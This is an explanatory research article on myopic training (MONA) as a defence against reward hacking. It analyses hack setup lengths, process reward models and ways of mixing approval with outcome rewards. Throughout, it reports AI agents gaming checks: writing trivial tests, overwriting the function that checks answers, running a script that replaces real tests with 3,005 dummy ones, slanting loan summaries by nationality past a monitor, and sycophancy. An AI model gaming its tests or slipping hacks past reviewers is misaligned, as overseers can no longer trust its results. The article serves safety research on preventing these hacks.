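A shorter horizon might not prevent the hack in another of their environments, a version of the boat race in which the agent earns reward for entering certain squares in the right direction. The trained models learned to step onto one of these squares, step back and step on again. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned an observed reward of about 22 this way and a hidden reward of about zero. A larger model without any training on the task went around the track properly and earned an observed reward of about 24 and a hidden reward of about 48. Going around would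 therefore have earned the trained models at least as much observed reward as the hack. According to Çağatan and Zhao, they missed it because they found the hack first and never tried a full lap. The hack earns reward every two steps, so even a window of M = 2 would include that reward.

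## Which reward hacks does a bounded horizon rule out?

A bounded horizon rules out hacks that take longer than the horizon to produce reward, unless the agent takes their early steps for some other reason. It doesn't rule out hacks that fit within the horizon, so the protection from a given horizon M depends on the shortest hack available in the task, which designers usually don't know.

The setup length of a reward hack is the number of steps from its first preparatory action to its payoff, counting both. If the setup length is greater than the horizon M, the payoff comes too late to count toward the first preparatory action, so training gives that action no credit for it. This protects a whole task only if M is smaller than the setup length of every possible hack, by every route the agent could take to it.

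"Payoff" here means the reward that makes the hack worth more than the honest alternative. In the grid world, the honest route earns one point at step 4, and the hack earns one at step 7 and another at step 11. The hack is worth more only once it earns the second point, so its setup length is 11. If the honest route took nine steps instead of four, the hack's first point would be the payoff and the setup length would fall to 7. A window of seven or eight steps would then include the hack's first point but not the honest reward, so a short horizon can favor a quick hack over slower honest work.

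An action is "preparatory" if the agent would have no reason to take it except for the hack. Reading the test files is often part of honest programming, so it isn't preparatory, even if the agent later uses what it read to cheat.

A hack can need only one unusual action and still have a setup length of two. Early in ordinary training on the loan task, before the agent learned to read its own slant better, a slanted summary was enough by itself. Farquhar and colleagues call this early version a single-step hack because it needed little coordination. But its reward came one step after the summary, so training with M = 1 gave the slant no credit.

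### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues support the case for M = 1 with a theorem that uses causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have a node for each action, state and reward, and an arrow from each node to the nodes it directly affects. They also mark some rewards as utilities, meaning that training maximizes them.

An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more utility by controlling that thing directly. Under ordinary training, the coding agent has a control incentive over its program's score when it writes the tests, because the tests affect that score and the score counts toward the reward for writing them. Under MONA, the tests still affect the score, but the score doesn't count toward that reward.

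Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that, with a single decision, a diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. In ordinary reinforcement learning, there is such a chain for every later reward $r_j$:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j .$$

(In this diagram, $s_i$ is the state that the action $a_i$ immediately affects.) The agent can therefore have a control incentive over every state and reward from step $i$ to the end of the episode. In MONA, the only chains that end in a utility are

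$$a_i \to s_i \to r^I_i \quad\text{and}\quad a_i \to s_i \to r^A_i ,$$

where $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The action still changes later states, but no arrow leads from those states to anything that counts for this action. The agent can have a control incentive over the present state, reward and approval, and over nothing later.

By the theorem, the agent can't gain from control in any task whose diagram lacks a chain of arrows. If there is a chain, the agent could gain in some tasks with that structure, but not necessarily in all of them. These conclusions hold only if the diagram is right. If the overseer looks at what happened next before giving approval, the diagram needs an arrow from later states to $r^A_i$, and the incentive returns.

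When M is greater than 1, the utilities are the rewards from $r_i$ to $r_{i+M-1}$ and the approval at the end of the window. The same criterion then allows control incentives over everything up to the end of the window and nothing after it. A longer window also makes the approval a target for longer schemes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that with M = 1, the agent may have an incentive to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is. With M = 5, it may also have an incentive to spend four steps arranging things so that the fifth looks good.

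The diagram treats the agent's later behavior as fixed, so it leaves out the indirect effect that rewards beyond the window can have through the training of later actions.

### When blocking the camera takes more boxes

Farquhar and colleagues tested the link between setup length and safe horizons in a modified version of Camera Dropbox. They replaced the two solid boxes with four semi-transparent ones and varied whether the agent had to put one, two or three of them in front of the camera to block it. Unlike enlarging the grid, requiring an extra box added steps to the hack but not to the intended task.

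The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned it. The researchers also counted how often the agent pushed in more than two boxes, which they regard as a more severe hack. They repeated the experiment with different amounts of noise in the approval. They conclude that a longer hack also allows larger steps. They add that in practice nobody will know how complex the hack is, so designers will need a conservative estimate.

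### Starting a hack by accident

The rule that M must be smaller than the setup length assumes that the agent starts the hack from the beginning. Suppose the agent in the grid world has already made the three moves that block the camera, for whatever reason. It is now at step 4, and the second point is eight steps away, counting the current one. Training with M = 8 can then reinforce the rest of the hack, even though the full setup length is 11. In general, if the agent has already taken $k$ steps of a hack with setup length $L$, a horizon of $L-k$ is enough.

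Farquhar and colleagues say they cannot prove that myopic training rules out a definite class of hacks, because an agent could still set up a hack by accident. They consider accidental setups much less dangerous than deliberate ones, because long-term hacks that look good are hard to find without planning.

Some arithmetic supports them, at least for an agent that explores at random. If it chooses among four directions, it makes three particular moves in a row about once in 64 attempts, and ten about once in a million. With M = 8, training can teach it to finish the hack whenever the camera happens to be blocked, but gives it no reason to block the camera more often, so it would hack in about 1.6% of episodes. With M = 11, training would also reinforce the first three moves, and the hack could become its usual behavior.

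This protection disappears if the setup moves also earn reward in the short run. Suppose the designers add a bonus of 0.05 points for moving boxes out of the middle of the grid, and all three setup moves earn it. With M = 7, the honest route is worth 0.96 at step 1, while the hack is worth 1.08 (one point for the first box, plus 0.15 in bonuses, minus 0.07 in step penalties). Training now favors the hack from its first move, although the second box is still four steps outside the window. Once the agent starts the hack, the second box soon comes within the window too.

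Language models don't explore at random either, and they can complete most of the steps toward a hack by doing honest work. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied 456 agent runs from three public benchmarks, in which human annotators identified 419 separate reward-hacking episodes. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run and the median first success 76%, typically after legitimate work. The weaknesses the agents exploited were already there when the runs began.

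*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar changes of course in large software projects. One agent worked for about 25 steps, concluded that the task couldn't be done honestly, and began planning to bypass the grader. Another gave up on a difficult part of a compiler at around step 513 and started writing outputs to match the visible tests. A training horizon wouldn't have to cover the earlier steps to reinforce the hack, because the agent took them for other reasons.

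Even without further training, an agent can also repeat a hack it found by accident. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games. The environment included a hidden way to get the solution. Three of the five models found it, often only after several games, and after using it once, they almost always used it again. One accidental discovery can therefore affect the rest of a long episode.

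### Hacks that fit into one step

No horizon rules out a hack that is rewarded in the step where it happens, such as looking up the expected answers. The blog post *Steering RL Training* describes another such hack, which appeared when researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems in a single response. The prompt named the function that would check the answer, and a flaw in the setup let the model's code replace that function with its own. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. In every run without countermeasures, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 training updates. The trained models hacked on about 79% of the test problems that had this flaw.

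Each episode was one response, so training with MONA on the same score would have been identical. The researchers could stop the hack by penalizing it, but they had to detect it first. The hacking rate fell to about zero with a perfect detector and averaged 15% with one that was right 90% of the time. A short horizon removes the need to recognize bad behavior for longer hacks, but not for this one.

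One-step hacks can be hard to find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each of which fits within one code submission. The easiest only require inserting a particular comment, while the hardest are difficult for the best open coding models. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen 3 models learned these hacks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. A short horizon won't prevent a hard one-step hack, though its difficulty may delay it.

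The size of a step matters for the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the limit on step size could be severe for a strongly superhuman agent, and that nobody can be certain where it lies. An agent can also put a long plan into a short step by writing a script. Desai and colleagues describe one attempt in which a script that ran during grading erased the real tests and inserted 3,005 dummy ones. The agent needed many steps to develop this attack, but an agent that already knew the trick could write the script in one.

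### How long are documented hacks?

Published cases range in length from a single response to dozens of steps. The units in this table differ in size, since a move in a grid world is much smaller than a complete answer to a programming problem.

| Hack | Source | Approximate setup length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up the expected answers in the tests | Farquhar and colleagues | 1 step |
| Replacing the function that checks the answer | *Steering RL Training* | 1 response |
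| Stepping on and off a rewarded square | Çağatan and Zhao | 2 moves |
| Writing trivial tests, then sloppy code | Farquhar and colleagues | 2 steps |
| Bypassing the grader of a large software project | Desai and colleagues | 30 to 40 steps or more in several attempts |

The long cases are probably shorter than they look, because an agent's log includes time spent exploring, trying things that failed and doing honest work. Training could reinforce a more direct version. The reward-hacking attempts in Desai and colleagues used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same tasks. None of the 132 bypasses that agents submitted in 1,300 runs earned reward, so these cases are evidence of what agents try, but not of what training would have reinforced.

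Zheng and colleagues classify hacks by the weaknesses they exploit and don't count steps. In 110 of their 419 episodes, the agent entered through one weakness and got its reward through another, for example by taking control of a trusted file and using it to supply a false score, so about a quarter of the hacks were chains of at least two parts. This isn't an estimate of how common such chains are in general, because the researchers selected the 456 runs from more than 31,000 and included some in which the agents had been prompted to cheat.

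A long task doesn't imply a long hack either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) varied the number of linked steps in a task and found that models generally cheated more in longer ones. But the rate rose sharply at the fifth step, then leveled off. That step was the first that the grader checked against criteria hidden from the agent, such as test data. The rise may therefore be due more to the agent's inability to check its own work than to the task's length.

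The timing of the reward also affects setup length. If an agent weakens a test at turn 3 and receives its only reward at turn 40, the hack has a setup length of 38. But the agent could make the same edit at turn 39 and submit at turn 40, for a setup length of 2. A horizon of M = 20 would give no credit to the early edit and full credit to the late one. Whether a horizon rules out a hack that the agent can postpone therefore depends on the setup length of the hack's shortest version.

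### Estimating the shortest hack

A designer can gather evidence that a horizon is too long much more easily than evidence that it is short enough. Any hack the designer finds puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, but a search that finds no hacks may have missed a short one.

Even widely used tasks contain hacks that their designers missed. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 tasks from popular benchmarks for command-line agents, all hackable. The exploits depended on the details of each task, not on shared grading software, so one repair couldn't fix them all. Which hacks a search finds also depends on the model used. In the software projects that Desai and colleagues studied, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. A search using only Claude Opus 4.7 could easily have missed hacks that GPT-5.5 would try.

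A conservative estimate could still start from a deliberate search for exploits. Before releasing their benchmark, Desai and colleagues told agents to look for ways to fool the graders instead of doing the tasks. They found and fixed 12 exploits. They repeat the search as the software that runs the agents changes, but acknowledge that it can miss new kinds of exploits. Zheng and colleagues instead look for weaknesses in a task's files and settings before any agent runs. On one benchmark, five passes of their method recovered 77% of the complete chains of weaknesses that agents had used, but identified the specific channel in only 43% of cases.

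The designer would then have to count only the steps each hack needs, leaving out any that the agent might take anyway while working honestly. Suppose the search finds a hack that took 35 steps, of which 20 were failed experiments and 9 were ordinary work on the task. That leaves 6 steps, so M should be at most 5, and lower to allow for shorter hacks that the search may have missed. Basing M on all 35 steps would have set it far too high.

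Closing off the easiest routes to a hack may leave only longer ones. Zheng and colleagues calculated that running the grader in an environment separate from the agent's would remove the exploited route in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks for four of their seven types of weakness. But none of the isolation measures they examined helped with graders that accept a run when something breaks, or graders whose criteria are too weak to tell good work from bad. Either kind of hack may be no longer than the submission itself, in which case even M = 1 would reinforce it.

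## How do outcomes get back into a short-horizon scheme?

Training with M = 1 keeps later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps only if the score for each step doesn't already include those later rewards. If the score depends on what the agent goes on to achieve, the agent again has a reason to set up high scores in advance. Outcome leakage is this dependence of step scores on real consequences that the designer wanted to exclude. In the extreme case, it makes myopic training equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

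### Putting the whole future into one score

Suppose approval equals the discounted value of the next state under the policy π that the agent currently follows:

$$r^A(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

The agent's total score for the step is then

$$r^I(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v^{\pi}(s')\big] = Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following π afterwards. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning changes the policy in the direction

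$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \nabla \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\; Q^{\pi}(s_i,a_i)\Big],$$

which makes an action more likely the more return it leads to. Myopic training uses the same formula with the step's own score in place of $Q^{\pi}$. Here the step's own score is $Q^{\pi}$, so the two updates are identical. They stay identical if the designer recalculates approval as the policy changes.

In the earlier coding agent example, trivial and thorough tests both earned 0.9 for validity, and the program then scored 1.0 on the trivial tests or 0.6 on the thorough ones. If the overseer adds approval equal to the average score of the programs that followed each kind of test, the totals are 1.9 for trivial tests and 1.5 for thorough ones. These match the totals from ordinary reinforcement learning, even though M is still 1. The overseer could also use the reward that followed in a single episode, which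 is a noisy estimate of the same average.

When approval is based on value under a fixed expert's policy, the agent can't learn a two-move shortcut whose second move the expert would never make. It can learn that shortcut when the value is based on its own current policy. The agent first learns the second move in states where it happened to make the first. Those states become more valuable, so approval for the first move goes up in the next round of training. The agent can learn longer shortcuts in the same way, from the last move backward.

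### Baselines and bootstrapping

Myopic training can still use value functions, because algorithms use them for two purposes and only one lengthens the horizon.

A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the score to make training less noisy. It may depend on the state but not on the action. Its average effect on the update in state $s$ is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\; b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

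because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. This holds for any baseline $b(s)$, including one that predicts the return for the entire episode. The objective stays the same because every action in the state loses the same amount.

Bootstrapping means using a value estimate for the next state in place of rewards that the agent hasn't collected yet. The next state depends on the action, so this estimate can favor one action over another. Both uses appear in the error behind the advantage estimates described earlier:

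$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V(s_{i+1}) - V(s_i).$$

The last term is a baseline, and the middle term is bootstrapping. Suppose the coding agent picks each kind of test half the time, so that $V$ predicts 1.7 at the start. With the baseline alone, both kinds get 0.9 − 1.7 = −0.8, and training favors neither. Adding the middle term gives trivial tests +0.2 and thorough tests −0.2, so training favors the hack again.

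To implement MONA for neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded episode into one-step sub-episodes, add approval to the reward and then run an ordinary update. The split removes the next state, so there is nothing to bootstrap from. Anyone who copies this approach should check how their training library handles the split, because some libraries add a value estimate when an episode stops at a time limit instead of finishing, which would bring the middle term back unnoticed.

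### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe, starting with the overseer's own forecast and ending with a replay of the real outcome.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | What the agent has an incentive to do |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Take steps that the overseer could build on |
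| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | Take steps whose usefulness the overseer can see |
| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Take steps that the predictor expects to score well, possibly including hacks |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward they get | Start hacks that the overseer might complete unknowingly |
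| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the result | Use any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real and does the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | Use any hack that pays |

The first method is among the safest but limits the agent the most. If the agent proposes an algorithm that the overseer couldn't implement, the overseer can't finish the task from there and so has no reason to approve it. The second method takes into account that people can often judge a plan they couldn't have devised or carried out. Farquhar and colleagues expect this method to be the right choice in many cases, and their main language-model experiments used this kind of approval.

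With the third method, nobody observes a real outcome, but the hack can still return. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality. They would correctly predict a high reward for the decision and have no reason to mention how the agent would get it. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it would succeed. The MONA paper also lists prediction markets among the legitimate ways to produce careful approval, which is in tension with this example. In a later note, the team wrote that the overseer must not use a highly accurate predictor to look into the future and then rate what it finds. A forecast protects against hacks only to the extent that a trusted person understands how the agent would reach the predicted result.

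An imperfect simulator gives some protection, because an agent whose approval comes from simulated outcomes has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues think this is better than nothing but loses most of MONA's benefit, and that a designer could just as well run ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator.

The team left it to others to test how safety changes along this list in a realistic setting. Heath tried to begin this work with small experiments in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. His classifiers learned from how sample episodes turned out, so his approval depended on outcomes. However, the labels recorded whether the agent had behaved as intended or had hacked, not how much reward it had collected. These labels count against the hack, but they require someone to recognize it in the sample episodes, which MONA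 is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Steering a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues tested the fourth method in the loan task, where the agent summarizes an application and then decides on it from the summary alone. They kept M = 1 but changed the source of approval for the summary. A frozen language model, no longer training, read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval.

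Because the frozen model now makes the decision that counts, the agent can't develop a private code with its future self. But it quickly learned what influenced the frozen model. It wrote favorable summaries for Welsh applicants and unfavorable ones for English applicants, and the frozen model decided accordingly without being told anyone's nationality. The researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications and found that the decisions depended on them. This did not happen when approval came from a language model that only rated the summary.

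Some invented numbers show the incentive. Suppose the frozen model accepts 80% of applicants after a favorable summary and 30% after an unfavorable one. As before, a decision earns 1 point if it accepts a Welsh applicant or rejects an English one, and loses 1 otherwise. A favorable summary for a Welsh applicant then earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and an unfavorable one for an English applicant earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Over equal numbers of both, the slanted summaries average 0.5, while summaries that ignore nationality can average at most 0.4. The frozen model needs no information about the scheme, only a tendency to follow a summary's tone.

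A frozen model would offer more protection against a hack that needs a cooperative partner. If the agent hid nationality in, say, the number of commas, a model that had never learned this code would ignore it, and the agent would get no reward for using it. But some hacks don't need a partner. In the coding exercise, even an honest frozen programmer would probably pass more of the trivial tests than the thorough ones, so approval based on that programmer's score would still favor trivial tests.

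### Process reward models that learn from final answers

A process reward model is a learned model that scores the intermediate steps of a solution. Whether it suits myopic training depends on the labels it learned from. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes correctness labels, which record whether a step is right in itself, from value labels, which record how likely the step is to lead to the right final answer. The two can disagree, since a logically correct step may not help reach that answer.

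People supplied correctness labels for PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to mathematics problems. Labels like these are close to approval in MONA's sense, but they are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to generate labels automatically. Many of these methods measure value.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced an influential method of this kind. To label a step, they give the solution up to that point to a language model, the "completer", which finishes it eight times. They then compare the eight final answers with the known one. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer:

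$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of correct completions}}{8}.$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one completion is correct and 0 otherwise. If six of the eight completions are correct after the second step of a solution and none is correct after the third, the second step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. The third step gets 0 for both and probably contains a mistake.

Wang and colleagues used hard labels for training because they were convenient, though they are much coarser. A step from which the completer succeeds only 10% of the time still has a 57% chance of being labeled 1 ($1 - 0.9^8$), and at a success rate of 50% the chance is above 99%. They trained the reward model on labels for about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to harder competition problems, then used it to reward each step during reinforcement learning. The accuracy of Mistral-7B,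 a small open model, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on the easier problems, compared with 81.8% when only the complete solution was scored.

The soft label estimates the value of the next state under the completer's policy, not the agent's. An agent trained on these scores with M = 1 gets credit for making a correct final answer more likely, even if that answer is twenty steps away. The optimization horizon is formally one step, but the effective horizon extends to the end of the solution. Farquhar and colleagues say this method is excluded by their rule against basing approval on observed consequences, and in their blog post they also rule out "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes."

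In mathematics with known answers, this does little harm, because it is hard to cheat a check against the right answer, and a step that makes right answers more likely is usually a good step. It would do more harm with a coding agent that can edit its own tests. Suppose three of eight completions pass if they start just before the agent weakens a test, and all eight pass if they start just after. The step that weakens the test then gets a soft label of 1.0, the highest possible.

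How much outcome information gets back into training also depends on when the reward model is trained. Wang and colleagues trained theirs before reinforcement learning began, so it reflected only the outcomes of earlier solutions. A trick that the agent discovered later would score well only if the model happened to rate it highly. PRIME, a 2025 method described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), instead keeps updating its reward model on the agent's latest attempts, using only labels for whether each attempt succeeded. If a new hack wrongly passes the check on the final result, the steps that lead to it can soon start to score well too.

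PRIME gets its step scores without labeling any steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) explains how this works. Researchers train a language model $\pi_\phi$ so that a whole response $y$ gets the reward

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and β is a constant. Training makes this number high for successful responses and low for failures. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step:

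$$r(y) = \sum_i \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}.$$

Each term is the score for its step, and every term comes from outcome labels. Adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* did not improve the scores, which suggests that those labels added little useful information to the outcomes. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to agents that act over many turns. Like SWEET-RL, it trains the step scores so that the better of two attempts at a task has the higher sum. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists other variants, including FreePRM, which derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer was correct.

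### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should measure how much the step changes the chance of success, rather than how high that chance is afterwards. Otherwise, a useless step gets a high score merely because the solution was already going well. They measure progress with a second policy μ, the "prover", which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step:

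$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s).$$

During training, each step then has the weight

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where the first term credits the final outcome in the ordinary way and α sets the strength of the progress reward. A step gets credit only for its own progress, not for progress at later steps, so the second term by itself is a myopic reward.

Now suppose the prover is the agent's own current policy. The weight becomes

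$$Q^{\pi} + \alpha\,(Q^{\pi} - V^{\pi}) = (1+\alpha)\,Q^{\pi} - \alpha V^{\pi}.$$

$V^{\pi}$ is a baseline that has no effect on the average update, so that update points in the same direction as training on outcomes alone. Setlur and colleagues note that this would make their method useless, so they choose a different prover. This is also a risk for a designer who wants a short horizon, because a reward for one step's progress can reproduce full-horizon training exactly.

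Using a different prover makes the training differ from ordinary reinforcement learning, but the rewards still come from final answers. A very strong prover can reach the right answer after almost any step and a very weak one fails after all of them, so neither shows which steps make progress. Provers of intermediate strength made training five to six times as sample-efficient as outcome rewards alone and improved accuracy by more than 6%. Setlur and colleagues say they want step rewards to maximize final correctness indirectly, which is sensible when the final answer can be checked reliably.

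Later systems can look much more like an overseer. StepWiser, a 2025 model that Liu and colleagues describe, writes out its reasoning about a step before judging it, but it learned to judge from labels that measure how each step changed the success rate of sampled completions. So a written explanation is not evidence that a score is independent of outcomes. AgentPRM, also from 2025, predicts values and advantages for agents that shop online or act in simple simulated worlds, where one step can change what later steps can achieve.

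In much of this work, the horizon is long in a second way. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the standard approach credits each step with the discounted sum of the later step scores. The errors in those scores then add up, and the model can learn to produce steps that the reward model overrates. Setting M = 1 would remove this sum, but not the outcomes that went into each score.

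### Judging an email before or after the reply

People can also let outcomes back in by waiting to see what happens before they give a score. In 2020 Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, disagreed about whether an overseer should do this.

One of Ngo's examples was an agent that sends an email. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can wait to reward the agent until a reply shows how well the email worked, and training passes the credit back to the email. With M = 1, a later reward doesn't reinforce sending the email, so the overseer has to judge the email before the reply arrives. Ngo considered this a severe handicap, since recognizing a good result is much easier than predicting one.

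Shah answered that the overseer can watch the whole episode before scoring each action separately. Ngo called this semi-myopia, because the algorithm is still myopic but the scores reflect real consequences.

Ngo agreed that this would reduce the handicap but argued that it also gives up protection against manipulation. If a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking the final result is wonderful, the overseer will approve of every action in the series after seeing that result. The overseer has then assigned credit by hand, just as the algorithm would have. Shah conceded that an overseer who worries about manipulation over N actions shouldn't let the episode run for N actions before scoring.

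Shah, though, thought the main benefit of approval was that small mistakes in it probably won't make catastrophic behavior optimal, as small mistakes in a reward function can. For example, nobody who watched the boat-racing agent go in circles would have approved of each turn. Ngo replied that a supervisor who watched that closely could also correct the agent under ordinary training.

Ngo and Shah also disagreed about whether forecasts are any safer than observations. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and might be swayed by the imagined propaganda. Ngo argued that a forecast too vague to sway the overseer is probably also too vague to show whether the paragraph will lead to a good novel. Shah put more hope in overseers that are more capable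 than the agent, such as a human judge helped by another AI system, and thought they might be able to judge actions without predicting their consequences.

The MONA paper agrees with Ngo about how waiting affects incentives, but draws the opposite conclusion about whether myopic training is worthwhile. The danger grows as the overseer waits longer. If the overseer sees the next $k$ steps before scoring an action, a hack with a setup length of up to $k+1$ can be rewarded even at M = 1. In the email example, waiting for one reply is enough to reward a false promise that delights the customer, as long as the overseer doesn't notice it is false.

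In a discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah later suggested a small exception for agents that use a computer. The overseer could see only the immediate next state, such as the page that opens after a click. Suppose the agent is booking a restaurant table and clicks "Menu" instead of "Book". An inattentive overseer might approve the click, but would notice the mistake when the menu appeared. Shah thought this seemed safe and would prevent many silly errors.

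That is plausible for single clicks, because one click leaves little room to arrange what the overseer will see. It is less plausible for large steps. If one step can run a script that disables the tests and then runs them, the immediate next state is a screen showing that everything passed.

### The case for hindsight

Liang and colleagues made the opposite proposal in 2025. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, overseers should see a simulated outcome of the AI's action before they rate it. This hindsight feedback is meant to reduce sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. If a chatbot assures someone that a weak business plan is sound, an overseer may rate the answer highly at the time. An overseer who first sees a simulation of the business failing will probably rate the answer lower.

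Sycophancy is a single-step hack, so MONA does nothing to prevent it. An overseer who judges without seeing consequences may even be easier to flatter. Farquhar and colleagues accept that single-step hacks need a remedy but prefer to look for it in scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI output they couldn't assess alone. They see their experiment with the frozen loan decision as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail, and they think foresight will be safer for future superhuman models.

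The two proposals address different failures, and the better choice probably depends on how much the agent can control the outcome the overseer will see. A chatbot that gives one piece of advice can do little to make a bad business look successful in a simulation, so hindsight mostly exposes bad advice. The loan agent wrote the only text the frozen model read, so it had a great deal of control over the decision that came back as approval. A software agent that can edit its own tests has at least as much control.

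## What happens when step approval and final outcome are mixed?

A designer who finds approval too weak a guide and outcomes too easy to hack may want to train on both. The usual method is to credit a weighted sum of the two to every step of the episode. The agent is then still trained over the full horizon, so a hack with a large enough payoff can outweigh the overseer's disapproval, and training favors a hack the overseer doesn't notice whenever the outcome has any positive weight. A designer can instead credit the outcome to only the last few steps, or give the outcome reward only when every step has passed review, but each of these methods leaves different hacks open.

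### The weight at which a hack wins

Let $w$ be the weight on the final outcome and $1-w$ the weight on step approval. The return for an episode of $T$ steps is then

$$G = (1-w)\sum_{i=1}^{T} r^A_i + w\,R,$$

where $r^A_i$ is the approval for step $i$ and $R$ is the outcome reward. Suppose that a hack earns $g$ more outcome reward than honest work but loses $\ell$ in approval over the episode. Training favors the hack when

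$$w\,g > (1-w)\,\ell, \quad\text{or}\quad w > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

If the hack gains 1 in outcome reward and loses 0.5 in approval, the mixed reward favors it when $w$ is above 1/3. If it gains 9 and loses 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.05. If the overseer doesn't notice the hack, $\ell$ is zero and any positive $w$ favors it. As with a discount factor, a large enough reward can still favor the hack when the weight is small.

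Lowering $w$ is also risky, because agents can hack approval too. Suppose an agent earns 2 extra points of approval by adding steps that look useful, but runs out of time and loses 1 point of outcome reward. This hack raises the total reward when $2(1-w) > w$, so preventing it requires a $w$ above 2/3. Preventing the first hack requires a $w$ below 1/3, so no weight prevents both. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that each component a designer adds to the reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

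### The 0.1 weight in the test-writing task

In the coding exercise by Farquhar and colleagues, the score for writing tests had a weight of 0.1 against the score for the program, which corresponds to $w = 10/11$, or about 0.91. At this weight, cutting the quality score for trivial tests from 1 to 0 would have removed only 0.1 points. Passing one more of the ten tests adds the same amount to the program's score, so trivial tests that helped it pass two more would still have led to a higher total score.

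A heavier weight on the tests wouldn't have solved the problem, though, because the scorer didn't measure coverage. It gave each test 1 point for being valid and correct, or 0.3 for only one of these, and averaged the results, so ten copies of one easy test could earn the maximum score. Varied tests risked more mistakes. Partway through training, the MONA agent tested a function on whole sentences and got some of the expected outputs wrong, while the ordinary agent used only single words. The step score may therefore have slightly favored easy tests, in which case more weight on it would have strengthened the hack.

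Training with full-episode credit produced the hack. Under MONA, the weight of 0.1 shrank the updates for test writing but couldn't change which tests scored best, because the program's score never counted toward the test-writing step.

### Letting the outcome reach only the last steps

A designer can credit every step with its own approval and add the outcome only for the last few steps. Suppose that a task has 40 steps, $w$ is 0.5, and the agent can weaken a test at step 3 for an outcome gain of 9 and an approval loss of 0.5. With full-episode credit, weakening the test gains 4.5 and loses 0.25. If only the last five steps are credited with the outcome, it loses 0.25 and gains nothing, however large the payoff. If the overseer doesn't notice the weakened test, there is no approval loss either, so training neither encourages nor discourages weakening it.

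The agent can still weaken the test at step 38, where the outcome counts and the threshold applies again. The outcome also doesn't guide the agent during the first 35 steps, so the overseer has to recognize good early work without it.

### Making approval a condition

With a gate, the agent gets the outcome reward only if every step passes review, and otherwise gets nothing. A hack that the reviewer notices therefore loses its entire reward, but an unnoticed one still earns the full amount, just as in outcome-based training.

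Real overseers miss some hacks. If a hack earns ten times as much reward as honest work and the overseer catches it 80% of the time, it still earns twice as much on average. Even if honest work is always approved, the overseer would have to catch more than 90% of hacks for honest work to earn more. If each honest step is approved 98% of the time, all the steps in a 40-step task are approved only 45% of the time.

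A gate also gives the agent a reason to get past the reviewer. In the loan task, the monitor almost never penalized the slanted summaries written by the agent with ordinary training, so a gate based on that monitor would have given nearly all of them full reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that step-by-step supervision can make a bad process harder to detect when later rewards still reinforce earlier steps.

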